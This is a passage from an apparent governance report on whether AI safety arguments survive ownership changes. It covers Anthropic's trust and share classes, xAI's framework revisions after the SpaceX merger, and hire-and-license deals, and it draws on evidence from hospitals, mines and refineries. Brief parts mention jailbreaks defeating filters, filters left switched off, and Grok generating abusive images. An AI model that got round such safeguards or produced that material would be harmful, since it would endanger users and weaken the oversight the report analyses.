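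In October 2026, the members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both probably held seats that the trust fills, because the other three seats were for the Amodeis and the unnamed director. KSL's report on the filing does not describe any committee power to halt a release, so a safety argument should not rely on the committee as an equivalent of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

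Nasdaq's rules exempt a "controlled company" from some ordinary governance requirements. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its directors. The company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, an executive, on its nominating and corporate governance committee, which would otherwise have to be independent.

### What happens when the special shares end

Founders lose their place in Founder LLC if they quit, die, sell too many shares or are removed for cause. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins. When it ends, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment, and Class E ends too. If the trust still holds its share, it continues to elect the majority of directors, and Class A holders elect the rest. The board also divides into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

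Control could become much more concentrated before then. If four founders left and nobody replaced them, two of the remaining three could still direct 50.1% of the votes. The number of people needed to decide most shareholder votes would have fallen from four to two without anyone selling a controlling stake or amending the certificate.

The prospectus also allows for the Class T share to end. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose", even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the share. The directors would still have a duty to balance profit with the public benefit, but no independent body could replace them for neglecting it. If shareholders then elected the trust's four directors under the general voting rules, and the Class F share still existed, the founders could choose the entire board.

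### Could shareholders still override the trust?

Suppose that the old threshold of 85% had survived the offering and applied to votes on general matters. All other shareholders together would have at most 49.9%, so they could not change the trust without the founders. The founders would need another 34.9 percentage points:

85 − 50.1 = 34.9

That is about 70% of the votes outside Founder LLC. Opponents holding just over 30% of those votes could block the change.

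The founders would start somewhat closer than this because they also own Class A shares. Their holdings in the prospectus total about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options. At the offering price of $83, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, which implies roughly 13 billion shares. Some of these, including Amazon's and Google's large stakes, carry no voting rights. The founders' Class A shares might therefore supply another 6 to 8 points, leaving them about 27 to 29 points short. They do not have to vote these shares as a group.

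However, the old threshold has probably changed. It counted only shares "entitled to vote generally", which would include Classes A and F but apparently exclude Class E, since employees can vote those shares only on limited matters. TheZvi reads the registration statement as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, Anthropic appears to have written a new rule that gives employees' votes a larger role. Libnanews confirms that Class T has its own amendment conditions but does not give them. Anyone relying on the trust in a safety argument should therefore check the certificate for the current threshold and the classes that count towards it, rather than repeat the 85% figure.

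TheZvi's conclusion matters because the chief executive and most of the staff, if they united as they did at OpenAI in 2023, might be able to overrule the trust by voting. A vote would be more orderly than a mass resignation, but it would also give them a formal right to do what OpenAI's staff and chief executive did to their board through pressure. Employees with many Class E votes have pledged stock to charity, so they may care more than most about the mission, but they would still be voting on a dispute between the trust and their own managers.

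### Which premises became stronger?

The new share structure strengthens any premise that investors might otherwise have undermined. Class A holders cannot elect a board that would cut the safety budget or switch off a filter to please customers. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports the prospectus's warning to investors that the structure could make an unwanted merger or the removal of directors more difficult. This also helps keep access to model weights restricted, because a hostile buyer is less likely to gain control of the company and its computers.

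The same change makes these protections depend on the founders. Four of the seven could probably approve a merger that required a general shareholder vote, if the board supported it. The founders may be trustworthy, and Anthropic describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". But a safety argument that assumes the company will not be sold now needs evidence about the founders' intentions and an account of what happens when they leave.

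The premise that the decider is independent becomes stronger because investors have less influence over executives, but weaker because executives have less reason to fear that shareholders will remove them for a bad decision. The founders have pledged 80% of their personal Anthropic equity to charity, which reduces what they can gain from a risky release. However, each founder's disclosed holding was worth about $20 billion at the offering price, so the remaining 20% would be worth about $4 billion. The trustees are more financially independent, and only they can replace the board's majority if it fails to supervise the founders.

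Even if the founders' control of the shareholder vote protects safety work from a shareholder revolt, a shortage of money may still threaten it, because the company would still have to honour its contracts with suppliers. By the time of the offering, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within 12 months. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the offering added roughly $79 billion. Anthropic could therefore pay for a pause of several months, but a long delay would reduce the revenue it needs for later payments.

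The premise that someone can halt a release depends much less on the new shares. The chief executive makes ordinary release decisions under Anthropic's safety framework, and the board can overrule him through its general authority. If the trust lost the right to elect most directors, the model test results would not change, but the founders would probably choose the directors who supervise the chief executive, himself a founder. A reviewer should then stop relying on the board as an independent check until someone shows that it would act against management.

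By contrast, replacing one trustee in an orderly way might require only a brief check of the new trustee's expertise and interests. Filling the vacancies with people who understand AI safety would strengthen the trust without changing its formal power.

### Should investors be able to remove the trustees?

Fried and Reiter compared OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's and concluded that investors should be able to remove a company's guardians. Fortune (2026) reported in June that they considered Anthropic the better model because a supermajority of its investors could terminate the trust. This power makes trustees more cautious and gives investors a lawful remedy if the trustees become incompetent or pursue their own aims.

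Critics have seen the same provision as a reason to doubt that the trust has any real power. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, which Zach Stein-Perlman wrote before he had obtained the certificate, argued that a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might control enough shares to remove the trust's powers. They might never have to do so, because trustees who knew about the threat could avoid decisions that investors disliked. Stein-Perlman also thought that Anthropic's refusal to publish the details suggested that they were weak. He accepted that others might need to step in if the trust collapsed or acted illegitimately, and did not argue that it should have as much power as possible.

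One reader replied that "powerless" was a large overstatement, arguing that a legislature's ability to override a veto does not make a president powerless, and that investors who need a large supermajority cannot easily override the trust. Another answered that a president can be effectively powerless when the opposing party has a disciplined supermajority. Who is right depends on who holds the shares, because an 85% threshold protects the trust well when ownership is dispersed but poorly when a few allies own almost everything.

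Another reply offered an innocent explanation for the secrecy. Anthropic might have worried that the trust looked too strong and that investors would fear a crisis like the one at OpenAI. Stein-Perlman doubted this because Anthropic sometimes advertised the trust's independence and said that some investors disliked it.

Some of the original concerns have weakened. Stein-Perlman worried about a provision that lets the company and long-standing shareholders "enforce" the trust. Morley and colleagues cite the Delaware statute that permits this, and a purpose trust needs someone to enforce it because it has no beneficiaries. The provision probably lets them sue trustees who break the trust's rules, rather than abolish the trust. Amazon and Google also turned out to hold stock without general voting rights. After reading the certificate, Stein-Perlman found no major flaw and called this a small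 positive update, but said his concerns about the Trust Agreement remained.

The offering has changed both sides' arguments. Fried and Reiter praised a check that belonged to investors, who would bear the cost if the trust went too far. If the founders now have to agree to any override, investors can no longer use that check on their own, and trustees have less reason to fear them. Stein-Perlman's concern about profit-driven investors is weaker for the same reason, but his point about unspoken threats applies to the founders and employees. Trustees might hesitate to oppose a popular chief executive if his colleagues could vote to change the trust.

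Some power to remove the trustees is defensible in a safety argument, because nobody can guarantee that a body that chooses its own successors will remain competent. But the people most likely to use that power should not be the people the trustees supervise. A removal vote that required the support of both outside shareholders and the founders would be safer in this respect than one that the founders and their employees could win alone.

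### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

In February 2026, Anthropic made a large change to its safety commitments while its owners, legal form and safety governance stayed the same. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if safeguards fell behind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* compares this pledge to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. It quotes a critic who recalls Anthropic's employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them in this way.

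Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the pledge. Anthropic would no longer commit to pausing if it lacked both adequate safeguards and a significant lead over its competitors. Any safety argument that relied on the pledge lost a premise that day, even if no model or filter changed.

The trust did not prevent the change. The trustees had a right to be heard on amendments to the policy but could not veto them. It is unclear what they advised. They may have agreed with Anthropic that a pause by one company would achieve little while others continued. If they disagreed, their main remedy was to replace directors, which is a severe response to a single amendment and would have come too late to stop it.

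The withdrawal of the pledge was public, so it did not contradict the premise that nobody can quietly weaken safety rules. But it shows that the trust's existence is poor evidence that a particular rule will last. A reviewer who reopened safety arguments only after a change of directors, owners or corporate form would have missed the withdrawal.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei made a new promise on the day of the listing. He said Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. TheZvi had read the registration statement as promising less, with Anthropic willing to admit outside evaluators on its own but to slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. The pause in releases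 that Amodei announced in November supports the stronger promise. But he could withdraw that promise without asking the shareholders or the trust, and it would not bind a successor. It is therefore useful evidence of how Anthropic will behave while Amodei runs the company, but much weaker evidence of what it will do after he leaves.

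## Who answers for the safety argument after a merger, a sale or the departure of the team?

A merger or sale can put a model under an organisation that had no part in writing its safety argument. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, went through two mergers in less than a year. It bought the social network X on March 28, 2025, and the rocket company SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX offered its shares to the public that June.

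SpaceX describes both mergers as deals between companies under common control, because Elon Musk controlled all of them. A rule that reopened safety arguments only when a new person took control would not have applied to either, even though the mergers changed which companies employed Grok's developers, paid for its safeguards and owed duties to shareholders.

### How xAI's safety promises changed

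Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's counterpart to a Delaware PBC. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment of its public impact and a published report. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* recounts that xAI gave up this status in May 2024, but the change drew little attention until CNBC found it in state records the following year. xAI had not yet published a safety framework, so the change did not undermine any published safety argument, but it did end the company's duty to have an outsider assess its public impact.

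xAI's first safety framework was a draft. In February 2025, xAI (2025) applied it only to future models and promised an update within three months. The first final version appears to be the one that xAI (2025) dated August 20, about three months late and nearly five months after the merger with X. xAI (2025) revised the framework on December 30, and xAI (2026) replaced it on June 30, nearly five months after the sale to SpaceX.

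| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest ownership change | xAI bought X | None since August | SpaceX bought xAI, then listed its shares |
| Who is responsible for risks | Unnamed "risk owners" | Unnamed "risk owners", who also audit compliance | Unnamed "risk owners" |
| Answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions | Fewer than 1 in 20 | Fewer than 1 in 20 | No figure |
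| Dishonest answers in a test of honesty | Fewer than 1 in 2 | Fewer than 1 in 2 | No figure |
| Reports by staff | Anonymous, with protection from retaliation | Anonymous, with protection from retaliation | "Employee escalation", with no promise of protection |
| Thieves that security should stop | Motivated non-state actors | Motivated non-state actors | Also insiders and state-sponsored groups |

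The June framework weakened some premises. Under the December version, a model that answered 8% of the restricted questions would have failed the test for release. Under the June version, xAI could judge the same result acceptable, and an outsider would have no published limit to check it against. Losing the honesty limit matters less, because a model could give dishonest answers 49% of the time and still pass. Dropping the promise to protect staff who report problems gives them less reason to expect their managers' support, though they keep any legal protection they have.

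Other changes made the framework stricter. In December, xAI said that the benefits of releasing a model might outweigh a risk found in testing. In June, it promised to proceed only if it judged the risks acceptable, and to do a full assessment at least once a year.

xAI also listed four events that may lead it to run smaller evaluations:

- the release of an updated model
- a serious incident
- a use or integration that materially increases risk
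- a reason to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has materially changed

The list does not include a change of owner. The fourth event could cover such a change if xAI had relied on its old management when it accepted the risks. But the framework provides for tests of the model, which would not show whether the new management will keep paying for filters.

### What the new owner changed

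These documents show what xAI promised and when, but not why the promises changed. In the June framework, xAI does not mention SpaceX or the sale and gives no reason for dropping the numerical limits. Much of the framework's vocabulary comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so European regulation is a more likely cause of the rewrite than the new owner. The December revision also had a legal cause. xAI stated that it complied with California's SB 53 and adopted the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The August version had focused on events with more than 100 deaths.

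It is also unclear which company now has to keep the framework's promises. xAI LLC issued the framework in June, but the headline *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) attributes a September release to SpaceX. New Mexico's December lawsuit over Grok named Musk and five companies, including SpaceX, X.AI Corp. and SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, according to *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (Faisal, 2026). None of the five is listed as xAI LLC, though one may be the same company renamed. A user who wanted to hold a company to the framework could not tell from the document which one is now responsible.

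Musk is SpaceX's chief executive and chairman. His Class B shares carry ten votes each, and their holders elect a majority of the board. If a safety argument relied on SpaceX's directors to stop a release Musk wanted, it would need evidence that they would defy the person who can replace them. The sale probably changed little in this respect, because Musk already controlled xAI.

Joining SpaceX could increase or reduce funding for Grok's safety work. SpaceX has far more money than an independent xAI would have had, especially after the share offering. But it reported a net loss of $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.67 billion, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and owed about $29 billion at the end of March. Safety work on Grok now competes for money with rockets, satellites and data centres.

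The listing gave outsiders some information, because US securities law requires a company to disclose its main risks to investors. The Jerusalem Post reported that SpaceX warned it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images made with Grok. SpaceX also named European, California and New York AI laws as risks for xAI, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). These disclosures help investors judge SpaceX's legal exposure, but they contain no commitment to keep a particular safeguard running.

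In the week after the sale became public, at least 11 engineers and two co-founders said they were leaving xAI, according to Liberal.gr's *TechCrunch*, a Greek-language summary of reports by TechCrunch and The Verge. Some planned new ventures. Musk said he was making xAI more efficient, while two anonymous former employees said staff had grown frustrated with the company's neglect of safety. SpaceX later told investors that it was still making "changes in personnel" related to its AI work, and that integrating an acquired business is "inherently complex, costly and time-consuming", according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*.

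The sale did not cause the neglect that these two people described, since at least one of them had left before this wave of departures. By then, people had already used Grok to make more than a million sexualised images, some of them of real women and minors. New Mexico alleges that xAI deployed Grok without adequate safeguards despite repeated warnings from employees, testers and users, according to Anews' *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026). Musk said in January that he knew of no naked images of minors generated by Grok, and no court had ruled on the state's claims when it filed them. If the claims are true, xAI was failing to act on warnings while its framework still promised to protect staff who raised concerns, and SpaceX took on that problem along with the model.

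### DeepMind's nine years inside Google

When DeepMind was sold to Google in 2014, its founders obtained a promise of an ethics board to oversee how Google used DeepMind's technology. Google did not disclose who sat on the board or what it decided, so a safety argument that relied on the board would have had a premise that nobody outside the company could check.

DeepMind's leaders then spent years seeking more legal independence, including a structure like those nonprofits use. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting that independence. Anyone who had assumed that DeepMind would soon be able to refuse Google's instructions needed to drop that assumption. But a reviewer watching only for formal changes would have had no reason to act, because DeepMind's owner and legal form stayed the same.

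In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. This brought DeepMind's researchers closer to the teams that build Google's products. It could make it harder to recommend delaying a release, but it could also give safety researchers earlier access to upcoming models. Google DeepMind published its first safety framework in May 2024. The merger may have made such a framework easier to apply across Google's models, although governments were also pressing developers to write one at the time.

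The 2014 sale was the only one of these events that changed DeepMind's owner. The 2023 merger probably mattered more for a safety argument about one of Google's models, because it changed who built the model and who decided on its release.

### When the team leaves and the product stays

In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, including two of its three co-founders, and paid for a licence to its models. The deal cost about $650 million in total, according to press reports. Inflection kept its chatbot, Pi, and appointed a new chief executive. That August, Google made a similar deal with Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to fictional characters. Google hired the two founders and some researchers and licensed the technology, while Character.AI kept the app and most of its staff.

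Neither product changed legal owner, so the company that had made promises about safeguards was still responsible for keeping them, though it might no longer have had the people to do so.

Suppose that twelve engineers maintain a chatbot's filters and a larger company hires ten of them. The filters stay on throughout, but two months later someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats them. The two remaining engineers did not train the filters and need four months to repair them, which is a month too long according to the simulation by Clymer and colleagues.

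Funding can fail in the same way. Much of the money from a hire-and-license deal may go to the investors instead of into the business, as reportedly happened at Inflection, and a company without its founders may find it harder to raise more. A safety argument that assumes regular tests by a paid red team then needs to be checked against the budget, even if nobody has decided to cut it.

These deals can also help. A licence fee may keep a struggling company in business, and a company that stops training its own advanced models has fewer dangerous capabilities to guard against. Character.AI said it would make more use of other companies' models, which could have better safeguards than its own. Switching models would also be a technical change, because the old test results would come from a system the company no longer ran.

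The larger company cannot simply reuse the old safety argument either. If the licence lets it run the models on its own servers, it has to check the filters and who can access the weights, as any buyer would. The engineers it hired know how the safeguards worked, but their former employer's promises do not bind the larger company.

The UK's competition regulator ruled in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, even though Microsoft had not bought the company. It cleared the deal because it expected no serious harm to competition. A safety reviewer could likewise ask whether the people who operated the safeguards had moved, whatever the legal form of the deal.

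Courts have not decided who answers for the product. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. A federal judge let her claims against Google proceed, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. Her son died about five months before the deal under which the founders left, so the case is not evidence that their departure made the app less safe.

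### What a successor must do to rely on the argument

Before citing an inherited safety argument, a successor should adopt it as its own. The successor can be a buyer, a merged company or, after a hire-and-license deal, the same company with a different team. Adopting the argument means that a person with authority over the model states in writing that the organisation makes the same claims and will keep the same promises, and lists every premise that depended on the previous owner or staff. For Grok, SpaceX would have to identify the company that trains and runs the model, confirm that xAI's framework binds that company, and name the risk owners. xAI's June framework renewed xAI's own promises after the sale but added none from SpaceX.

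A buyer's lawyers could adopt every document on the day a sale closes without anyone checking that the buyer can operate the safeguards. The successor should therefore also show that it can. It could check that the filters run on every route people use to reach the model, list everyone who can copy the weights, and stage an unannounced drill in which a tester reports a serious jailbreak. If the new team responds more slowly than the safety argument requires, the argument fails, even though every promise is still in force. A buyer with more engineers and better security might do well in the drill, which would give it stronger evidence than the seller had.

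Offshore oil and gas operators have a similar duty to revise the safety case when an installation changes hands. An AI developer's successor may need time before it can run a drill. It could reasonably rely on the old argument for a few weeks if the same staff still operate the same system under a contract with the seller, but that justification would no longer hold once most of the staff had left.

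If the successor cannot operate the safeguards, it should publicly withdraw the safety argument. It could then limit the model to uses that are safe without them, pay another company to supply filters and write a new argument around those, or take the model offline. If no organisation adopts the argument, customers and regulators should treat it as withdrawn, because nobody has promised to make its premises true.

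## Do organisations become less safe when their owner or legal form changes?

Some organisations become less safe after a change of owner or legal form, some become safer, and many show no measurable difference. Too few AI developers have gone through such a change for anyone to measure its effect, so the evidence comes from hospitals, factories, coal mines and power plants.

Most of the studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how an outcome changed at organisations that got a new owner, then subtract the change over the same period at similar organisations that kept theirs. If infections rose by 5 per 10,000 patients at hospitals that changed hands and by 2 at the others, the estimated effect is 3 per 10,000. The subtraction removes trends that affect every hospital, but it cannot fully correct for how buyers choose hospitals, because one that was about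 to get worse anyway might also be easier to buy.

### Hospitals and nursing homes

The closest parallel to OpenAI's conversion is a hospital that becomes a for-profit business. Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha compared 237 US hospitals that did so between 2003 and 2010 with 631 that did not. They looked at the two years before each conversion and the two years after it (Becker's Hospital Review, *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn’t mean lower quality, study finds*). Profit margins improved at the converted hospitals, but quality of care and death rates did not change relative to the other hospitals. The data covered about 1.8 million patients at the converted hospitals (Healio, *Converted for-profit hospitals improved revenues, not outcomes*, 2014), so a large rise in deaths would probably have been visible. Older studies, mostly of conversions in the 1990s, generally suggested that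 deaths rose along with margins (The Incidental Economist, *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?*), so the reassuring result may not hold for every period.

Purchases by private equity firms had worse results. These firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit some years later. Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023) used records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, to compare 51 hospitals that private equity firms had bought with 259 matched hospitals. Complications that patients picked up in hospital rose by 25.4% relative to the matched hospitals, which was 4.6 more per 10,000 stays, according to The Hospitalist. Bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes inserted into a large vein, rose by 38%, Harvard Medical School reports, even though the hospitals were inserting fewer lines.

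Deaths in these hospitals fell slightly, but by 30 days after discharge there was no difference in deaths. Kannan and colleagues suggest that the hospitals admitted younger patients and fewer poor ones, and transferred more patients elsewhere. Someone who looked only at deaths in hospital might have concluded that the purchases had made patients safer. *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health* (Jiao, 2025) also found a change in who the hospitals treated. After private equity firms bought 66 hospitals, the share of births there to patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, fell by 12% relative to 290 matched hospitals.

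*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta et al., 2024) found that private equity ownership of nursing homes raised patients' mortality by 11%. The study accounted for differences between homes' patients and attributed part of the effect to lower nurse staffing. Evidence on legal form is weaker. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care*, a review, reports that some quality measures declined after homes in the United States and Sweden became for-profit. But homes that converted from for-profit to nonprofit were generally already improving beforehand, so the new legal form cannot explain all of their improvement.

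Other healthcare purchases made little difference. Dixit, Philips and colleagues (2026), in *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations*, found no meaningful change in hospital admissions after private equity firms bought primary care practices, and a modest fall in emergency visits. *Change of Ownership and Quality of Home Health Agency Care* covers 429 agencies. Three years after a change of owner, their official quality ratings had risen by almost half a star. But the ratings rely partly on the agencies' own reports, and insurance claims showed no change in hospital admissions or emergency visits, so the agencies may have improved their reporting more than their care.

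### Factories and mines

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that private equity firms made workplaces safer when they bought publicly traded companies. The study matched 244 buyouts between 1997 and 2007 to injury records from more than 13,000 workplaces, and compared them with workplaces of similar size in the same industries. From the four years before a buyout to the four years after, yearly injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 employees, or 11% to 15%. Underreporting is unlikely to explain the fall, because government inspectors who arrived unannounced also found fewer violations.

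The improvement began in the second year. In interviews, executives attributed it to a focus on core operations and closer monitoring at all levels of the company. Replacing the chair or adding directors was not measurably related to the size of the improvement, and injuries fell less when the company replaced its chief executive. The new owners' actions inside the workplaces seem to have mattered more than changes to the board.

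Coal mines became more dangerous when they moved from private companies to listed ones, according to *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021), a working paper that had not been peer reviewed. It followed 4,257 US mines. Some became part of a listed company when it bought them, and others when their owner went public. Output per hour of work rose by 13%, and inspectors cited the mines for 57% more violations that they judged unlikely to cause an accident. Violations they judged reasonably or highly likely to cause one did not increase significantly.

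Deaths rose by about 0.1 per mine per year, more than four times the sample's average of 0.022. Because deaths are rare, this estimate is less certain than the one for violations. The sample leaves out the Upper Big Branch disaster, which killed 29 miners in 2010, because regulators had classed the mine as a joint venture.

Gilje and Wittry think pressure on managers partly explains the effect, which came entirely from years when coal prices were falling. Shareholders at a listed company cannot easily tell whether low profits come from low prices or bad management, so managers who fear for their jobs may raise output by taking risks that probably won't materialise. Mines in listed companies also committed more violations after the government moved its inspectors farther away, while privately owned mines did not.

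Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found signs of similar pressure across many industries. They looked at companies whose profits exactly met or barely beat stock analysts' forecasts, since managers at these companies are more likely to have strained to reach the target. Missing a forecast can be expensive, as when eBay's share price fell 22% after it missed by a penny per share (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, 2017). The sample covered 868 firms from 2002 to 2011 (Metroforensics, 2017). About one worker in 24 was injured each year at firms that just reached the forecast, against one in 27 at firms that missed it or beat it comfortably (OHS Insider). After allowing for other differences, the gap was 5% to 15%. The extra injuries were accompanied by heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending.

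Not all attention from the stock market has this effect. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, particularly where internal governance is weak. Gilje and Wittry also cite research by Christensen and co-authors, which found that mines became safer and less productive after a US law made listed companies include mine safety records in their financial reports. Whether investors encourage managers to improve safety or neglect it may therefore depend on whether they can see how safe a company is as well as how profitable it is.

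### Nuclear power plants

About half of US commercial nuclear reactors changed hands after states opened their electricity markets to competition. Utilities with regulated prices sold them to independent companies that charged market prices for power. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared reactors that changed hands with reactors that did not, and found that safety improved after the sales. In a summary for LSE (2014), she suggested that independent owners had more reason to manage and maintain their reactors well. The utilities had gained less from good management and maintenance because regulators let them charge enough to cover their costs.

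*Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, a replication by Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai, casts doubt on the improvement. Lei and Tsai re-examined unplanned emergency shutdowns, a main measure of reactor safety, and corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods. The effect became much smaller, and was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). The researchers disagree about whether the sales made the reactors safer, but neither analysis found that the sales made them less safe.

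Hausman acknowledged that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so she had to assume that it rises and falls with smaller events such as emergency shutdowns. She also argued that nuclear plants always need strict regulation. Federal inspectors already supervised the plants in her study, and the buyers needed the regulator's approval for the licence transfers, so her result is weak evidence about sales in an industry without such supervision.

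### The Texas City refinery

Accident investigators can trace a catastrophe back through years of decisions, which a statistical study cannot do. On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) set out the causes in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Workers restarting a unit pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without draining any. A faulty gauge showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed through an open stack and formed a vapour cloud, which ignited near trailers full of contractors.

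BP had acquired the Texas City refinery when it merged with the oil company Amoco in 1999. It replaced Amoco's centralised safety management with a decentralised system and disbanded the central group for process safety (preventing fires, explosions and chemical leaks). It also told its refineries to cut their cash costs by 25%. One refinery manager thought the full cut was unsafe and refused to make it. Texas City came close to the target by cutting maintenance, inspection staff, training and fire drills. Its spending on equipment to keep the plant safe and legally compliant fell by 45% in a year.

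BP's policy required managers to ensure that organisational changes did not endanger operations. At its Texas City refinery, managers discussed the changes informally but generally did not use the company's review procedure. The refinery had nine managers in about a decade. An internal study in 2002 warned of a possible major accident after more than 80 leaks of flammable material in two years, but BP did not adequately correct the problems.

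The merger does not explain everything, because BP inherited part of the problem from Amoco. Maintenance spending fell by 41% between 1992 and 1999, mostly under Amoco. In 1997 Amoco replaced the unit's open stack with similar equipment when it could have installed a flare, which would have burned off the vapour safely. According to EHS Today's *CSB*, BP disputed that budget cuts had harmed safety and said that its own investigation had not found them to be a root cause. The CSB's evidence about maintenance, staffing and training makes BP's position hard to accept.

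In *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, the CSB repeated its conclusion that the disaster would have been less likely if BP had assessed the safety effects of its changes to staff, policies and organisation. This is an expert judgement about one refinery, Texas City, which investigators studied because it exploded. The case shows how a merger can contribute to a catastrophe, but we can't estimate from it how often that happens, because other companies may have merged and cut costs just as deeply without an accident.

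After the accident, the CSB asked OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, to require safety reviews of mergers, staffing changes and budget cuts. OSHA replied that its existing rule already covered such changes and offered guidance to its inspectors, according to the CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013). The CSB considered the reply inadequate because the rule does not explicitly mention organisational changes. The recommendation was still open in March 2025.

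Texas City's rate of personal injuries was very low before the explosion, and BP's managers took this as a sign that the refinery was safe. Most recorded injuries are falls, strains and cuts, which have different causes from explosions. This limits what the buyout study can show, because a new owner could reduce everyday injuries while letting the risk of a disaster grow.

### What separates the harmful changes from the harmless ones?

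No study has compared all these industries directly, so any explanation of why the results differ is partly guesswork. Debt is one plausible reason, because a company with large interest payments has less money for maintenance and staff. Cohn and colleagues found that injuries fell less after buyouts with more debt, although they had debt figures for only some of the companies. Debt seems to make harm more likely but not inevitable, since injuries fell on average even though buyouts usually add a lot of debt.

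The effects of staffing cuts also depend on which jobs are lost. The buyouts in the injury study reduced employment mainly at workplaces where injuries were already rare, which suggests that many of the lost jobs were in offices. Gupta and co-authors found cuts among the nurses who cared for patients, and Texas City cut its central training department from 28 people to eight. A count of total redundancies would not separate these cases. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* reports that 71% of nurses in for-profit hospitals called their staffing unsafe, against 54% in nonprofit hospitals. This compares different types of hospital at one time, so it cannot show what happens when a hospital converts.

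Harm also seems less likely when buyers or owners can see it. Diners can look up a restaurant's health rating, and Cohn and colleagues cite research by Bernstein and Sheen that found these ratings improved after private equity buyouts. A nuclear plant's owner loses income whenever a reactor shuts down unexpectedly. A hospital patient, by contrast, can rarely tell in advance how carefully nurses will look after a central line. If few patients choose another hospital because of infections, an owner who spends less on preventing them may lose little business.

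### What carries over to AI developers?

The causes of harm carry over to AI developers better than the measured effects do. Customers notice when a model is slow, expensive or too ready to refuse their requests, but they can't easily tell when a filter against bioweapon requests has stopped running. Anthropic itself took 11 months to find that its filters were off for contractors. A new owner who weakened this safeguard would probably lose few sales, so there would be little warning from the market.

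The low injury rate at Texas City also has a counterpart in AI. After a merger, a developer could report fewer offensive answers and user complaints while its team that tests for catastrophic misuse shrinks. The reported figures would be accurate, but only the cut to the team would bear on the safety argument. The home health ratings are another reason for caution, because much of what outsiders know about AI safeguards comes from developers' own reports.

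Stock-market pressure affects some companies more than others. Managers of listed coal companies could lose their jobs if profits fell, but outside shareholders have less power to push Anthropic's founders or Musk into taking risks. OpenAI's directors would be more exposed to this pressure after a listing. Anthropic's commitments to buy and lease computing capacity could affect it much as debt would.

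The size of the effects does not carry over at all. Kannan and colleagues needed about 4.8 million hospital stays to detect 4.6 extra complications per 10,000. Catastrophes caused by AI are too rare to study in this way, and there are only a few leading developers. Suppose that each of five developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that changes of owner double this to 2%. If the chances are independent, the probability of seeing no catastrophe in ten years, or 50 developer-years, is:

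Without the changes: 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

With the changes: 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

Even if the changes had doubled the risk, the chance of having no incidents in ten years would be more than one in three. The percentages are invented, but smaller ones would make the problem worse. Developers also replace their models every few months, so it would be hard to tell whether a change in the number of incidents came from the new owner or the new model.

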